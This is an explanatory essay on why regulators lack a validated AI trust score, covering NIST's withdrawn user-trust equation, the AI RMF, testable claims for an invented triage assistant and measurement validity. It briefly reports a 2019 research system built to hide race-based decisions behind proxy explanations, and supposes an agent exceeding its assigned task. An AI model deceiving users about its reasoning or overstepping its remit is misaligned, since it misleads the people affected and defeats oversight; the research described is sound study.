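# The scientific basis for measuring AI systems, and why policymakers have no trust score

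## What an AI trust score would be, and what officials have instead

An AI trust score is a number that measures how far people can rely on a particular artificial intelligence (AI) system to do a specific job under specific conditions. A grade from A to E could do the same, and "trust level" means either one. Companies sell ratings they call trust scores, but nobody has a validated measure for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that take on whatever task a user types in. Officials therefore have no validated score to use when they approve a product for public hospitals or choose between two bidders.

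Officials have better tools for regulating other products. US law limits how many kilowatt hours a refrigerator of a given size may use per year. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) describes the test procedures, labels and rules for review behind that limit, all of which took decades to develop. The same paper describes proposals for managing AI risk as mainly qualitative, in that a developer should follow certain processes and document them. An official can check that paperwork and still not know whether the product works well enough.

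In an invented example, a company sells an assistant that advises emergency-department nurses which patients can safely wait. It reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs, then marks each patient "see now" or "can wait". A regulator would like to give it a rating such as "level B, for adult patients, with a nurse making the final decision". A level is meaningful only within its domain, which here consists of the task, the patients, the setting and the nurse's oversight.

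### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when its failure would leave them worse off. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on the system for a stated job, whether or not anyone does. Reliance is the act of depending on the system. Many psychologists, however, use "trustworthiness" to mean the user's impression of a system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness and notes that either can exist without the other.

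*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) cites the human-factors researcher B. Muir, who noticed that some bank customers used cash machines and others did not, although the machines were the same for everyone. Muir concluded that the difference had to lie in the customers. If the machines paid out correctly, a survey of trust among customers who avoided them would have given good machines a low score.

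A 2019 experiment showed that misleading explanations can cause the opposite error, leading users to trust a system that does not deserve it. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard Business School, and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania built an AI system designed to mislead people, VentureBeat (2021) reported. Such a system can decide on prohibited grounds, such as race, while its explanations mention only a permitted proxy, such as postcode.

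People also use software they did not choose. In *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life, Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, writes about programs that track employees' pace so that employers can fire the slow ones. The employees "use" the program every shift, but this is no evidence that they trust it. *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, by Singh and Mayer, makes the more general point that people rely on things for reasons other than trust, such as the lack of a workable alternative. If the hospital in the invented example ordered every nurse to consult the assistant, its logs would show complete reliance from the first day, whether or not the nurses trusted it.

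People's reported trust in AI can even contradict their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. An official with only a survey or only usage figures therefore has poor evidence of whether people trust a system, and hardly any of whether it is trustworthy.

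Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI" altogether. They argue that trust needs a partner capable of good will, and that a person can rely on an AI system only in the way one relies on a chair. They may well be right, but this matters little to the regulator, who wants to know whether relying on the assistant is justified. That question applies to anything people rely on, whether or not it is capable of good will.

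### What a measurement would need

A trust level also has to apply to something specific. The model is the trained network, while the system also includes the model's tools, instructions, safeguards and users. In the invented emergency department, a large AI company might supply the model, a vendor might supply the instructions and the link to patient records, and the hospital might set the rule that a nurse decides. If the vendor rewrites the instructions, the advice may change even though the model hasn't. Singh and Mayer go further, arguing that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness apart from the organisation that uses it, because the organisation's aims shape what the system does to people.

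An evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system does. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule, which makes it cheap to run and convenient for comparing systems. Benchmarks usually test models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards, has tried a broader approach in its ARIA programme. According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI* (an executive order of September 2026 replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence), ARIA assessed applications at three levels. Model testing checked claimed capabilities and safeguards. In red teaming, testers attacked the system to try to draw out behaviour that its rules forbid. Field testing examined the application in regular use.

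Metrology, the science of measurement, requires any measurement procedure to have a defined quantity, a stated uncertainty, and results that different laboratories can reproduce. A clinical thermometer easily meets these requirements. Temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer. The manufacturer checks the instrument against known temperatures and can state its error, say a tenth of a degree either way. Another make of thermometer in another hospital gives the same reading, within the two instruments' margins of error.

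Suppose the invented assistant gives the expected answer on 92% of 500 written cases. That figure is a valid count of answers, but the regulator wants to know about clinical judgement, which has no unit. Clinical judgement is a construct, an abstract property that people can measure only through indicators. The test has construct validity if its 500 cases capture that property. The 92% also lacks a margin of error, and a second laboratory that wrote its own 500 cases might get 85%.

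Even with a thermometer, people have to decide what temperature counts as a fever. Somebody would likewise have to decide how many wrongly delayed patients are too many, because measuring the assistant can't determine that number.

### NIST's 2021 proposal to quantify user trust

In May 2021 NIST (2021) announced a draft on how people decide whether to trust AI, written by its psychologist Brian Stanton with the computer scientist Theodore Jensen. The draft contained an equation:

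*user trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness*

User trust potential stands for the user's personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with other AI systems. Perceived system trustworthiness is itself the product of two factors. The first is the user's experience of the system, such as how easy and pleasant it is to use. The second is the user's judgement of nine technical characteristics. In Stanton and Jensen's calculation of this second factor, the user rates how much each characteristic matters for the task, and the ratings become weights that add up to 1. Dividing the measured value of each characteristic by the risk of the situation, on a scale from 1 to 10, shows whether that value is good enough. The total is the sum of the nine results, each multiplied by its weight.

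They illustrate this with made-up figures for a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care (risk 10) and a student using a music recommender (risk 2).

| Characteristic | Importance to the doctor | Diagnostic system | Importance to the student | Music system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
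| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Both systems are 90% accurate. Dividing that accuracy by risk gives 0.09 for the doctor and 0.45 for the student. NIST made the same comparison in its announcement, using cancer diagnosis as the medical example. A listener can skip a wrong song, but an AI that is only 90% accurate is more worrying when it diagnoses cancer.

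Stanton and Jensen work out only the accuracy row. Extending their arithmetic to all nine rows gives about 0.07 for the diagnostic system and 0.29 for the music system, even though the diagnostic system equals or beats the music system on every row. Because the formula divides every value by the risk, even a flawless diagnostic system could not score above 0.10 in the doctor's setting. Stanton and Jensen call the equation illustrative, so the particular numbers deserve no weight, but the results show that the score is a forecast of how readily a person will go along with a system. It is sensible for a doctor to hesitate more than a music listener, but a regulator who read the score as a grade for the system would approve the music recommender and reject the better-built diagnostic system.

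The NIST draft focused on perception because a system can meet every technical requirement and still go unused, and its actual trustworthiness affects users only so far as they perceive it. NIST distinguished the nine factors from the technical requirements for trustworthy AI, which it was drawing up separately. The draft ended with seven research questions, including which personal attributes make up user trust potential, what scale to use for "good enough", and how to rate risk. Without answers to these questions, two laboratories could hardly have computed the same score for the same doctor.

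Keyes objected to the whole approach. If mistrust is a fact about users' perceptions, the remedy is to change those perceptions, and the system needs to change only as a means of doing so. The equation also covers only one user and one system, leaving out the company behind the system. With two colleagues, Keyes had interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The interviewees expected the assistants to work but objected to how Apple and Amazon used their data, so making an assistant more reliable would, if anything, have made it worse for them.

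The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, noted in *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022) that the draft did not define its nine characteristics, although the draft's table of contents listed a table that might have done so. It also noted that the "user" in the medical case is the doctor, while the patient bears the consequences. The institute wanted "loyalty" added to the list, meaning whose interests the system serves. A diagnostic system loyal to the hospital might hold down the cost of care in ways that harm the patient. The same gap appears in the invented triage assistant, where the equation would include the nurse's confidence but leave out the person in the waiting room.

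VentureBeat discussed the proposal alongside an IBM Research study in which people predicted a person's income with the help of an AI prediction. Showing them the AI's confidence raised their trust but did not improve their decisions.

The closest NIST came to a reply was at the launch, before most of this, when Stanton said that the model rested on other people's research and asked what work might provide "experimental validation of these ideas". NIST promised on its project page to review and adjudicate all comments before publishing a final version. It withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and gave no reason in the notice.

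The research continued in a more modest form. NIST's *Questionnaire Exploring Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to survey 1,200 members of the public in six groups of 200. Each group would read short scenarios about AI systems and answer one of two existing questionnaires on trust in automation. The scenarios would give the AI's accuracy as 75% or 99%, or leave it out. NIST has since reported that, among federal employees and the general public, results from such questionnaires mostly matched the predictions of trust theory. So psychologists can measure trust reasonably well. But the participants were imagining the systems, so a survey of this kind cannot show whether any real system deserves the level of trust people report.

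### What officials have instead

In the month it withdrew the draft, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which turns from the user's impressions back to the system. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is voluntary and applies to any sector. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
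- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

The list has no units or pass marks, and NIST lets each organisation decide, within the law, how much risk to accept. Among the difficulties of managing AI risk, it names a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for both risk and trustworthiness. It warns that people can game or oversimplify a measure, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in operation. A human baseline for comparison is hard to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the risk is high or that it is low.

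Elham Tabassi, chief of staff at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said that effective AI governance starts with developing metrics for trust, according to Defense One's *'Major Technical Challenges' Hinder Path to Responsible AI, NIST Official Says* (2023).

Academic work on AI ethics has not settled what "trustworthiness" means. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences in the field. They found 241 papers that used the word and kept 43. They excluded, among others, papers that discussed the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. The papers they kept often emphasised technical precision over the social setting in which a system operates, and the concept remained contested. Two honest researchers can therefore both give an official results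 on "trustworthiness" after testing different things.

A later statement from inside NIST describes a more basic problem than the framework did. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates leading AI models, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned NIST to lead the science of such evaluations. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for CAISI after that plan by Keller, Steed and Bergman, says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Agreement on methods would not fix a report that does not state what it measured.

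They sort the open questions into three groups. The first is validity, which covers whether a test measures the property it claims to and whether its results hold in other settings. The second is interpretation, which covers error margins, human baselines, fair comparison between models, and reports detailed enough for a reader to judge. The third is measurement in the field, where evaluators would have to trace what a system changes after people start using it.

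NIST's newer work helps organisations build their own tests. A draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, open for comment until October 2026, gives a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's goals; TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. This may suit a hospital well, but two hospitals with different goals would produce different assessments, which a regulator could not simply compare. NIST is also revising its risk framework. On the web edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency notes that the Action Plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which addresses the measurement problem.

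A regulator who wants a level for the invented triage assistant would thus have to produce the evidence or commission it. The work falls into six steps:

1. State the claim: which job, for which patients, under whose oversight, and how much failure is acceptable.
2. Build a test that captures the property in the claim.
3. Run the test often enough to state the error.
4. Check the results against what happens to patients in use.
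5. Combine the separate results into one level.
6. Have other testers reproduce it.

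## Stating what the system is to be trusted to do

Nobody can test the hypothetical triage assistant until somebody writes down what it has to get right. Philosophers who study trust between people have explained why "the assistant is trustworthy" is not enough.

### Trust has three places

People usually trust someone to do a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* expresses this as "A trusts B to do X", a formula it takes from the political scientist Russell Hardin. A parent who trusts a neighbour to mind the children has to think the neighbour competent at that, but not at everything. Hardin's explanation of why people trust is limited in the same way. A shopkeeper who wants to keep a customer has a selfish reason to look after the customer's interests, but Hardin argues in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that such a reason supports trust only "in the relevant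 matter".

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as a relation in which A trusts B with C, something A values. She imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He means well, but he has acted untrustworthily as a babysitter because nobody entrusted him with the decoration. Baier admits that her scheme distorts some cases, where it is hard to say what C is, but she expects it to help more than it hinders.

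The philosopher Onora O'Neill says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the sensible reply to a pollster who asks "Do you trust teachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus.

The philosopher Paul Faulkner of the University of Sheffield argues that "X is trusting" and "X trusts Y" are more fundamental than the three-place form. He may be right about trust between friends, but a regulator has to decide whether nurses may use a piece of software for a particular purpose.

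A trust level for an AI system "in general" doesn't state what the system is trusted to do. Averaging over many jobs would not solve this, just as averaging a teacher's marks for reading lessons and for driving would not help a head teacher choose a minibus driver. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, similarly complains that ranking schools by the number of exam passes assumes that marks in all subjects are equivalent, which goes well beyond the evidence. She thinks overall trustworthiness is particularly hard to judge, but that people luckily seldom need to judge it. They usually need to know whether a specific claim or commitment will hold.

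### Writing the claim

A testable claim could follow this template:

> When [users] use [system and version] for [task] on [population], under [oversight], [failure of a stated type and severity] happens in at most [rate] of cases, with [confidence]. The existing method fails in [baseline rate] of cases. The claim expires on [date] or after [change].

For the invented triage assistant, the slots could read:

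| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 3.2: the model, the vendor's instructions and the link to patient records, all frozen |
| Task | Mark each patient "see now" or "can wait", using the nurse's notes and the vital signs |
| Population | Adults who arrive at the emergency departments of four named hospitals |
| Users and oversight | Trained triage nurses, who write the notes and make the final decision |
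| Type and severity of failure | The assistant marks "can wait" for a patient who needs urgent care, meaning a doctor within 30 minutes |
| Maximum failure rate | 1 in 1,000 of the patients it marks "can wait" |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Baseline | The rate for the same nurses without the assistant, counted in the same way |
| Lapse | After 12 months, or sooner if the vendor changes the system or a hospital changes its triage rules |

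In one sentence, of the patients the assistant says can wait, at most 1 in 1,000 needs urgent care, at 95% confidence.

Brett Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends a similar claim for an invented legal-research assistant at an Ontario law firm. The firm should say that a frozen version of the application, followed by a set review procedure, will produce memos with less than a 3% chance of a substantive defect. The claim covers only requests about termination clauses in employment contracts that meet a written rule. Saying that "legal capability transfers to practice" would give the firm nothing to check.

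The population matters because the failure rate depends on which patients arrive. Suppose 10,000 adults arrive at one department and 1,000 of them need urgent care. The assistant marks 6,000 patients "can wait", of whom 6 are urgent, so it just meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. The vendor then installs the same version in a department where 2,000 of every 10,000 adults need urgent care. If its error rates for urgent and non-urgent patients stay the same, it will mark about 5,340 patients "can wait", of whom 12 are urgent. That is more than twice the limit.

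An assistant could also meet the limit by marking almost no patients "can wait", which would be safe but useless. The regulator would need a second claim, for instance that the assistant marks "can wait" for at least half of the patients who really can wait.

Nurses affect the assistant's advice as well as the final decision, because the assistant bases its advice on what they type. A hurried nurse who enters four words gives it less information. The 1 in 1,000 figure applies to the assistant's advice before the nurse accepts or overrules it. A limit on how many urgent patients end up waiting after the nurse's decision would be a separate claim and need its own evidence.

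Confidence of 95% means that a system whose true failure rate exceeded 1 in 1,000 would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Reaching that confidence for such a rare failure takes thousands of test cases. The baseline shows whether meeting the limit would be an improvement. An assistant that fails at the limit of 1 in 1,000 does better than nurses working alone if they wrongly leave 3 in 1,000 patients waiting, but worse if they leave 1 in 5,000.

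The claim needs an expiry because evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Reynolds would reopen the legal claim after a serious incident or any change to the model, the database, the instructions or the review procedure. The firm can often reuse its definitions, reference answers and scoring rules, but it needs new evidence about the outputs if the model has changed materially. If the supplier won't freeze a version or explain what it changed, Reynolds would allow only a narrower or conditional approval.

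### How cars and medical devices limit the domain

For an automated vehicle, the domain is called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed the driving system. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways in good condition, in slow traffic and fair weather. Another drives only inside a fixed area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

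The boundary creates duties for the maker. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must drive safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a driver. A maker that can't show the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them. It also can't leave out difficult events that fall inside the boundary. Under a legal text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, an automated driving system, unlike driver assistance, can manage every situation reasonably expected in its domain without the driver's help.

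Medical regulators assess a device for its intended use, which EU law calls its intended purpose. The manufacturer states this use on the label and in the instructions, and must produce evidence for it. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specified the camera to be used.

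The main difference is who checks that the system is used within its stated limits. An automated car has to detect fog itself, whereas a medical device depends largely on people reading the label. American doctors may legally use a device outside its label to treat a patient, but the evidence behind the authorisation doesn't cover that use.

The invented triage assistant could borrow from both fields. It can check a patient's age and refuse to advise on children, or stop when a blood-pressure reading is missing. Its safe state would be to give no advice, so the nurse decides as before. It probably can't detect that a nearby hospital has closed and that sicker patients have started to arrive, so managers at its own hospital would have to watch for that.

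### Who decides that 1 in 1,000 is acceptable

Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows about 44 wrong markings a year in a department where the assistant marks 120 patients a day "can wait". In return, other patients might reach a doctor sooner. Good measurements could show the size of both effects, but not how much harm to some patients is acceptable in exchange for shorter waits for others.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission faced the same question about automated vehicles in a joint report of 2022. Some people argued that the vehicles would have to be substantially safer than human drivers, because the public does not accept injuries from bad driving and treats such driving as a crime. Others worried that pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people could be worse off even if total casualties fell. The commissions concluded that the acceptable level of risk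 is "a political question, best taken by ministers", and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a safety standard. Parliament later set the aim, in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, that the vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The United Nations body for vehicle rules has also avoided a single number. It adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told a UN session in March that the drafts depend more on such arguments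 and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. This leaves room for judgement about unfamiliar technology, but it also requires officials to decide for each vehicle whether the argument is good enough.

In Reynolds's example, the law firm chooses how much defective work it will accept (3%) and how much evidence it wants first (95%), and it has to justify both numbers by their consequences. The firm also adds a rule that no benchmark could have supplied, which is that a single citation leading nowhere in a final memo defeats the claim, however good the rest of the work is.

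Emergency patients bear the risk of bad triage and usually can't choose between hospitals, so the case for letting the vendor or each hospital set the limit is weak. A testing laboratory has no mandate to set it either. A health minister, or a regulator who answers to one, could set it in public after hearing from patients and nurses. Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the test results, because it is tempting to accept whatever rate the product has achieved.

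Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each group of patients or only on average. Suppose 10% of the patients marked "can wait" speak little of the nurse's language, and the assistant is wrong for 5 in 1,000 of them. If it is wrong for 0.5 in 1,000 of the others, the overall rate is 0.95 in 1,000, and the assistant passes.

### When sound results do not add up

A vendor may have no direct evidence for the claim a hospital cares about, only a benchmark score for the model and a separate study of how well nurses catch errors. It may then invite the hospital to combine the two. Reynolds argues that even when two inferences are each justified, the chain that joins them may not be.

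The argument starts from what Reynolds calls projectibility, which is whether the evidence justifies a particular step from observed cases to unobserved ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before a certain date has been green. That fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green and, equally well, the hypothesis that they are "grue", where a thing is grue if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and first examined afterwards. The two hypotheses make different predictions only about emeralds first examined after that date. In the same way, a high score on legal questions fits both "this model can reason about law" and "this model can answer legal questions when somebody supplies the relevant texts". More questions of the same kind may never distinguish the two.

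In Reynolds's constructed example, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions about text it is given, and lawyers who review an application's drafts catch 99% of the fabricated citations. The application's search also misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the drafts don't show the omission. One memo in five is therefore defective even though both results are true, because the benchmark didn't test search and the review study counted only fabricated citations. A buyer who saw only those two results might wrongly conclude that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound.

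Reynolds cites Magesh and colleagues, who examined legal-research tools that vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because they drew on trusted databases. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Results from different studies can't always be combined, even when the studies cover the same systems in the same place. Suppose the hospitals want to know how many urgent patients would still be left waiting after the nurse's decision. In one study of several invented triage assistants, those with higher benchmark scores give less wrong advice, and 10 of every 1,000 patients the top scorer marks "can wait" are in fact urgent. In another study of the same assistants and patients, nurses catch 90% of the wrong advice. Multiplying 10 by the 10% that nurses miss gives 1 urgent patient left waiting for every 1,000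 marked "can wait".

Let B be the benchmark score, D whether the advice is wrong, and Z whether an urgent patient ends up waiting. The correct calculation adds up the possible values of D:

*P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)*

The nurse study measures P(Z | D), the chance that wrong advice gets past a nurse, averaged over all the assistants. The formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance for an assistant with this particular score. The two are equal if the score doesn't help predict whether a nurse will notice an error. But weak assistants may make blatant mistakes that nurses nearly always catch, such as telling someone with crushing chest pain to wait, while the best assistant may fail mostly on heart attacks that feel like indigestion. If nurses catch only half of the best assistant's errors, 5 urgent patients are left waiting for every 1,000 it marks "can wait", five times the number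 predicted.

The hospitals could avoid the problem by watching nurses use the chosen assistant and counting the outcome directly. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local study takes the place of the benchmark instead of confirming it. The law firm does the same with 200 past requests of each of two types. In the hypothetical results, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses has a substantive defect, and the claim passes. For requests about how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 18 of 200 memos have one, and the claim fails. A single level for "employment law" would have hidden this difference.

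Reynolds concedes that the argument fits within existing theories of validity. The figures are invented, so they show that chains can break but not how often. An evaluator whose broad claim fails can also abuse the method by narrowing the claim until some version passes. Registering the claim before the test makes this harder, but a regulator still has to ask whether the remaining claim is broad enough to be useful.

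### Systems without a fixed domain

One objection is that a template like this can't apply to general-purpose AI, whose users may ask for anything. The comparable case in vehicle engineering is a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive everywhere. Its operational design domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, and the standard for describing domains applies mainly to the more restricted levels 3 and 4.

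The usual reply is that each deployment has a fixed domain, even if the model does not. The invented triage assistant could run on the same model as a tax adviser and a homework tutor, but the regulator would still have only one task and one set of patients to consider. Reynolds makes a similar point about evidence. The developer can describe the model and its tests, but only the deployer can define which cases the system receives, sample them from its records and see what happens after review.

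The reply works as long as the deployment really is narrow. If the triage assistant has a text box that answers any question, a nurse will eventually ask it about a drug dose. The vendor then has to block such questions or make a separate claim about them.

An open-ended chatbot for the public has no such limits. A user may ask for a recipe and, two messages later, whether the dish is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The company could make a claim about one type of use, such as adults' questions about combining common medicines. The chatbot would then need to recognise those questions, much as a vehicle has to detect the edge of its domain, and have a safe response ready, such as sending the user to a pharmacist. It often won't know the user's age or illnesses, and no nurse checks the answer. A claim about the whole chatbot would again fail to specify what it is trusted to do.

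It is harder to state what an agent is trusted to do, because an agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. If a clerk asks an agent to sort out an overdue invoice, it may search the mailbox, edit a spreadsheet, write to the supplier and set up a payment. Because the agent picks these tasks, an evaluator can't easily list them in advance and draw a sample. Like Baier's babysitter, the agent may also take on more than anyone gave it to do. The employer can still restrict the agent's access, for instance by letting it draft payments but not send them. That would support a claim about one kind of harm, that no payment leaves without a clerk's approval, but it wouldn't show whether the agent handles invoices well.

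## Turning trustworthiness into something a test can measure

The claim about the invented triage assistant concerns something people can count, wrong "can wait" markings. Many other properties people want from a trustworthy system are harder to count. Suppose the vendor adds a third marking, "unsure", and advertises that the assistant "admits when it is unsure". Nurses would welcome this because it would show them which patients to look at twice. A regulator who wants to check the vendor's claim has to turn it into a test.

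### From an idea to a score

Political scientists have long had this problem with democracy, because they disagree about what the word means but still have to classify or score countries. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels, from the idea to the result. The background concept is everything people mean by the word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a particular group of researchers adopts. Indicators are the procedures for applying that definition to cases, and scores are what the procedures produce. The measurement is valid if people can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the chosen definition.

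*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to AI systems that generate text and other content. Its main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would first choose the groups, then list linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal. They would then write instructions for the people who count those patterns in a system's outputs.

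Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the background concept to a dataset. Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define stereotypes only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

For the invented assistant, the steps could look like this:

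| Stage | "Admits when it is unsure" |
|---|---|
| Background idea | Modesty, honest confidence, asking for missing facts, handing hard cases to the nurse |
| Precise definition | The assistant marks a patient "unsure" when the notes and vital signs don't settle whether the patient can wait, and only then |
| Indicators | The share of unclear cases it marks "unsure", and the share of clear cases it marks "unsure" |
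| Items | 400 written cases, of which a panel of senior nurses judges 200 to be clear and 200 unclear |
| Score | The share for unclear cases minus the share for clear cases, in percentage points |

If the assistant marks 150 of the unclear cases "unsure" (75%) and 30 of the clear ones (15%), it scores 60. An assistant that marks every patient "unsure" scores 0, and so does one that marks none. But an assistant that marks 100% of the unclear cases and 40% of the clear ones also scores 60, and it would interrupt the nurses much more often. The regulator should therefore publish both percentages along with the score.

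The definition of "unsure" matters more than the arithmetic. The regulator could have defined "unsure" cases as those in which the assistant is likely to be wrong. Suppose a patient's notes plainly point to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the assistant still marks "can wait". The case is clear under the table's definition, so the assistant was right not to mark it "unsure", but under the alternative it should have done so. Nurses would probably prefer the alternative, since they want to know when the advice is bad. The table's definition is easier to test, because the panel can sort the cases before anyone runs the assistant.

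Adcock and Collier would call this a dispute about the concept, which researchers should settle with reasons tied to their purpose. Whether the 400 cases fit the chosen definition is a separate dispute. Wallach and colleagues argue that keeping the two apart has the practical benefit of letting people without technical training join the first. If the definition is written down, a patients' group can object to it, which it could hardly do if the choice existed only in the scoring code.

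If the senior nurses can't agree on which cases are unclear, the regulator may have to go back and change the definition.

### How the test could fail

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had put in front of "validity". The main distinctions between types of validity come from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which grew out of a committee's work on what researchers should investigate before publishing a psychological test.

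A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the situations that interest the tester. Cronbach and Meehl define the range of those situations and then sample from it systematically. The triage test would lack content validity if its writers had made every unclear case by deleting the blood pressure, because an assistant could score well by detecting blank fields. In a real department, a case may be unclear because the patient plays down the pain or because the nurse's note contradicts itself.

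Criterion validity is agreement between the test and some independent measure that people care about. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a job applicant can arrange blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. For the regulator, the criterion could be how often an assistant in a working department marks an urgent patient "can wait". If ten assistants take the test and the high scorers make this mistake as often as the low scorers, the test has no criterion validity for this purpose, perhaps because the most dangerous errors involve patients whose notes look complete.

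Construct validity matters when no set of test items and no single criterion fully defines the property being measured. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes it unlikely that the test is really measuring academic ambition.

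Psychologists later named the two kinds of evidence in this example. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree strongly with measures of other properties.

To check convergent validity, the regulator could have each of the ten assistants give a percentage chance that its marking is right. Assistants that do well on the "unsure" test should also give lower percentages for unclear cases. If the two methods rank the assistants quite differently, at least one method is a poor measure, or the two rest on different definitions.

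The test would lack discriminant validity if it ranked the assistants in almost the same order as a reading-comprehension test did, because it might just be measuring comprehension. A cruder test that searched the assistants' explanations for phrases like "I may be wrong" could measure politeness instead.

### Matching the claim to the test

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so the same benchmark can support a narrow claim but not a broad one. The paper distinguishes constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from directly measurable criteria, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook.

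The evidence required depends on how far the claim goes beyond the test. A developer that tests a model on algebra questions and makes a claim about how well it answers algebra questions mainly has to show that the items cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the developer tests the model on olympiad problems and makes a claim about algebra textbooks, it also has to show that performance on the olympiad problems predicts performance on the textbook problems. A claim about reasoning also needs evidence that scores correlate with other measures of reasoning (convergent evidence) and not with measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant evidence). The framework also covers the consequences of using a test, such as results that put some groups at a disadvantage.

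*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the method to three questions: exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%.

- A high score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
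- It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific questions in general, which would need other fields, such as medicine, and open-ended answers.
- It gives little support to a claim about general reasoning.

These verdicts are the researchers' own, and they label them subjective. The two publications disagree about GPQA. The brief says its results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, while the paper says this is unverified without a comparison with other science tests. Officials can ask the three questions themselves, but they will often need a specialist to judge the answers.

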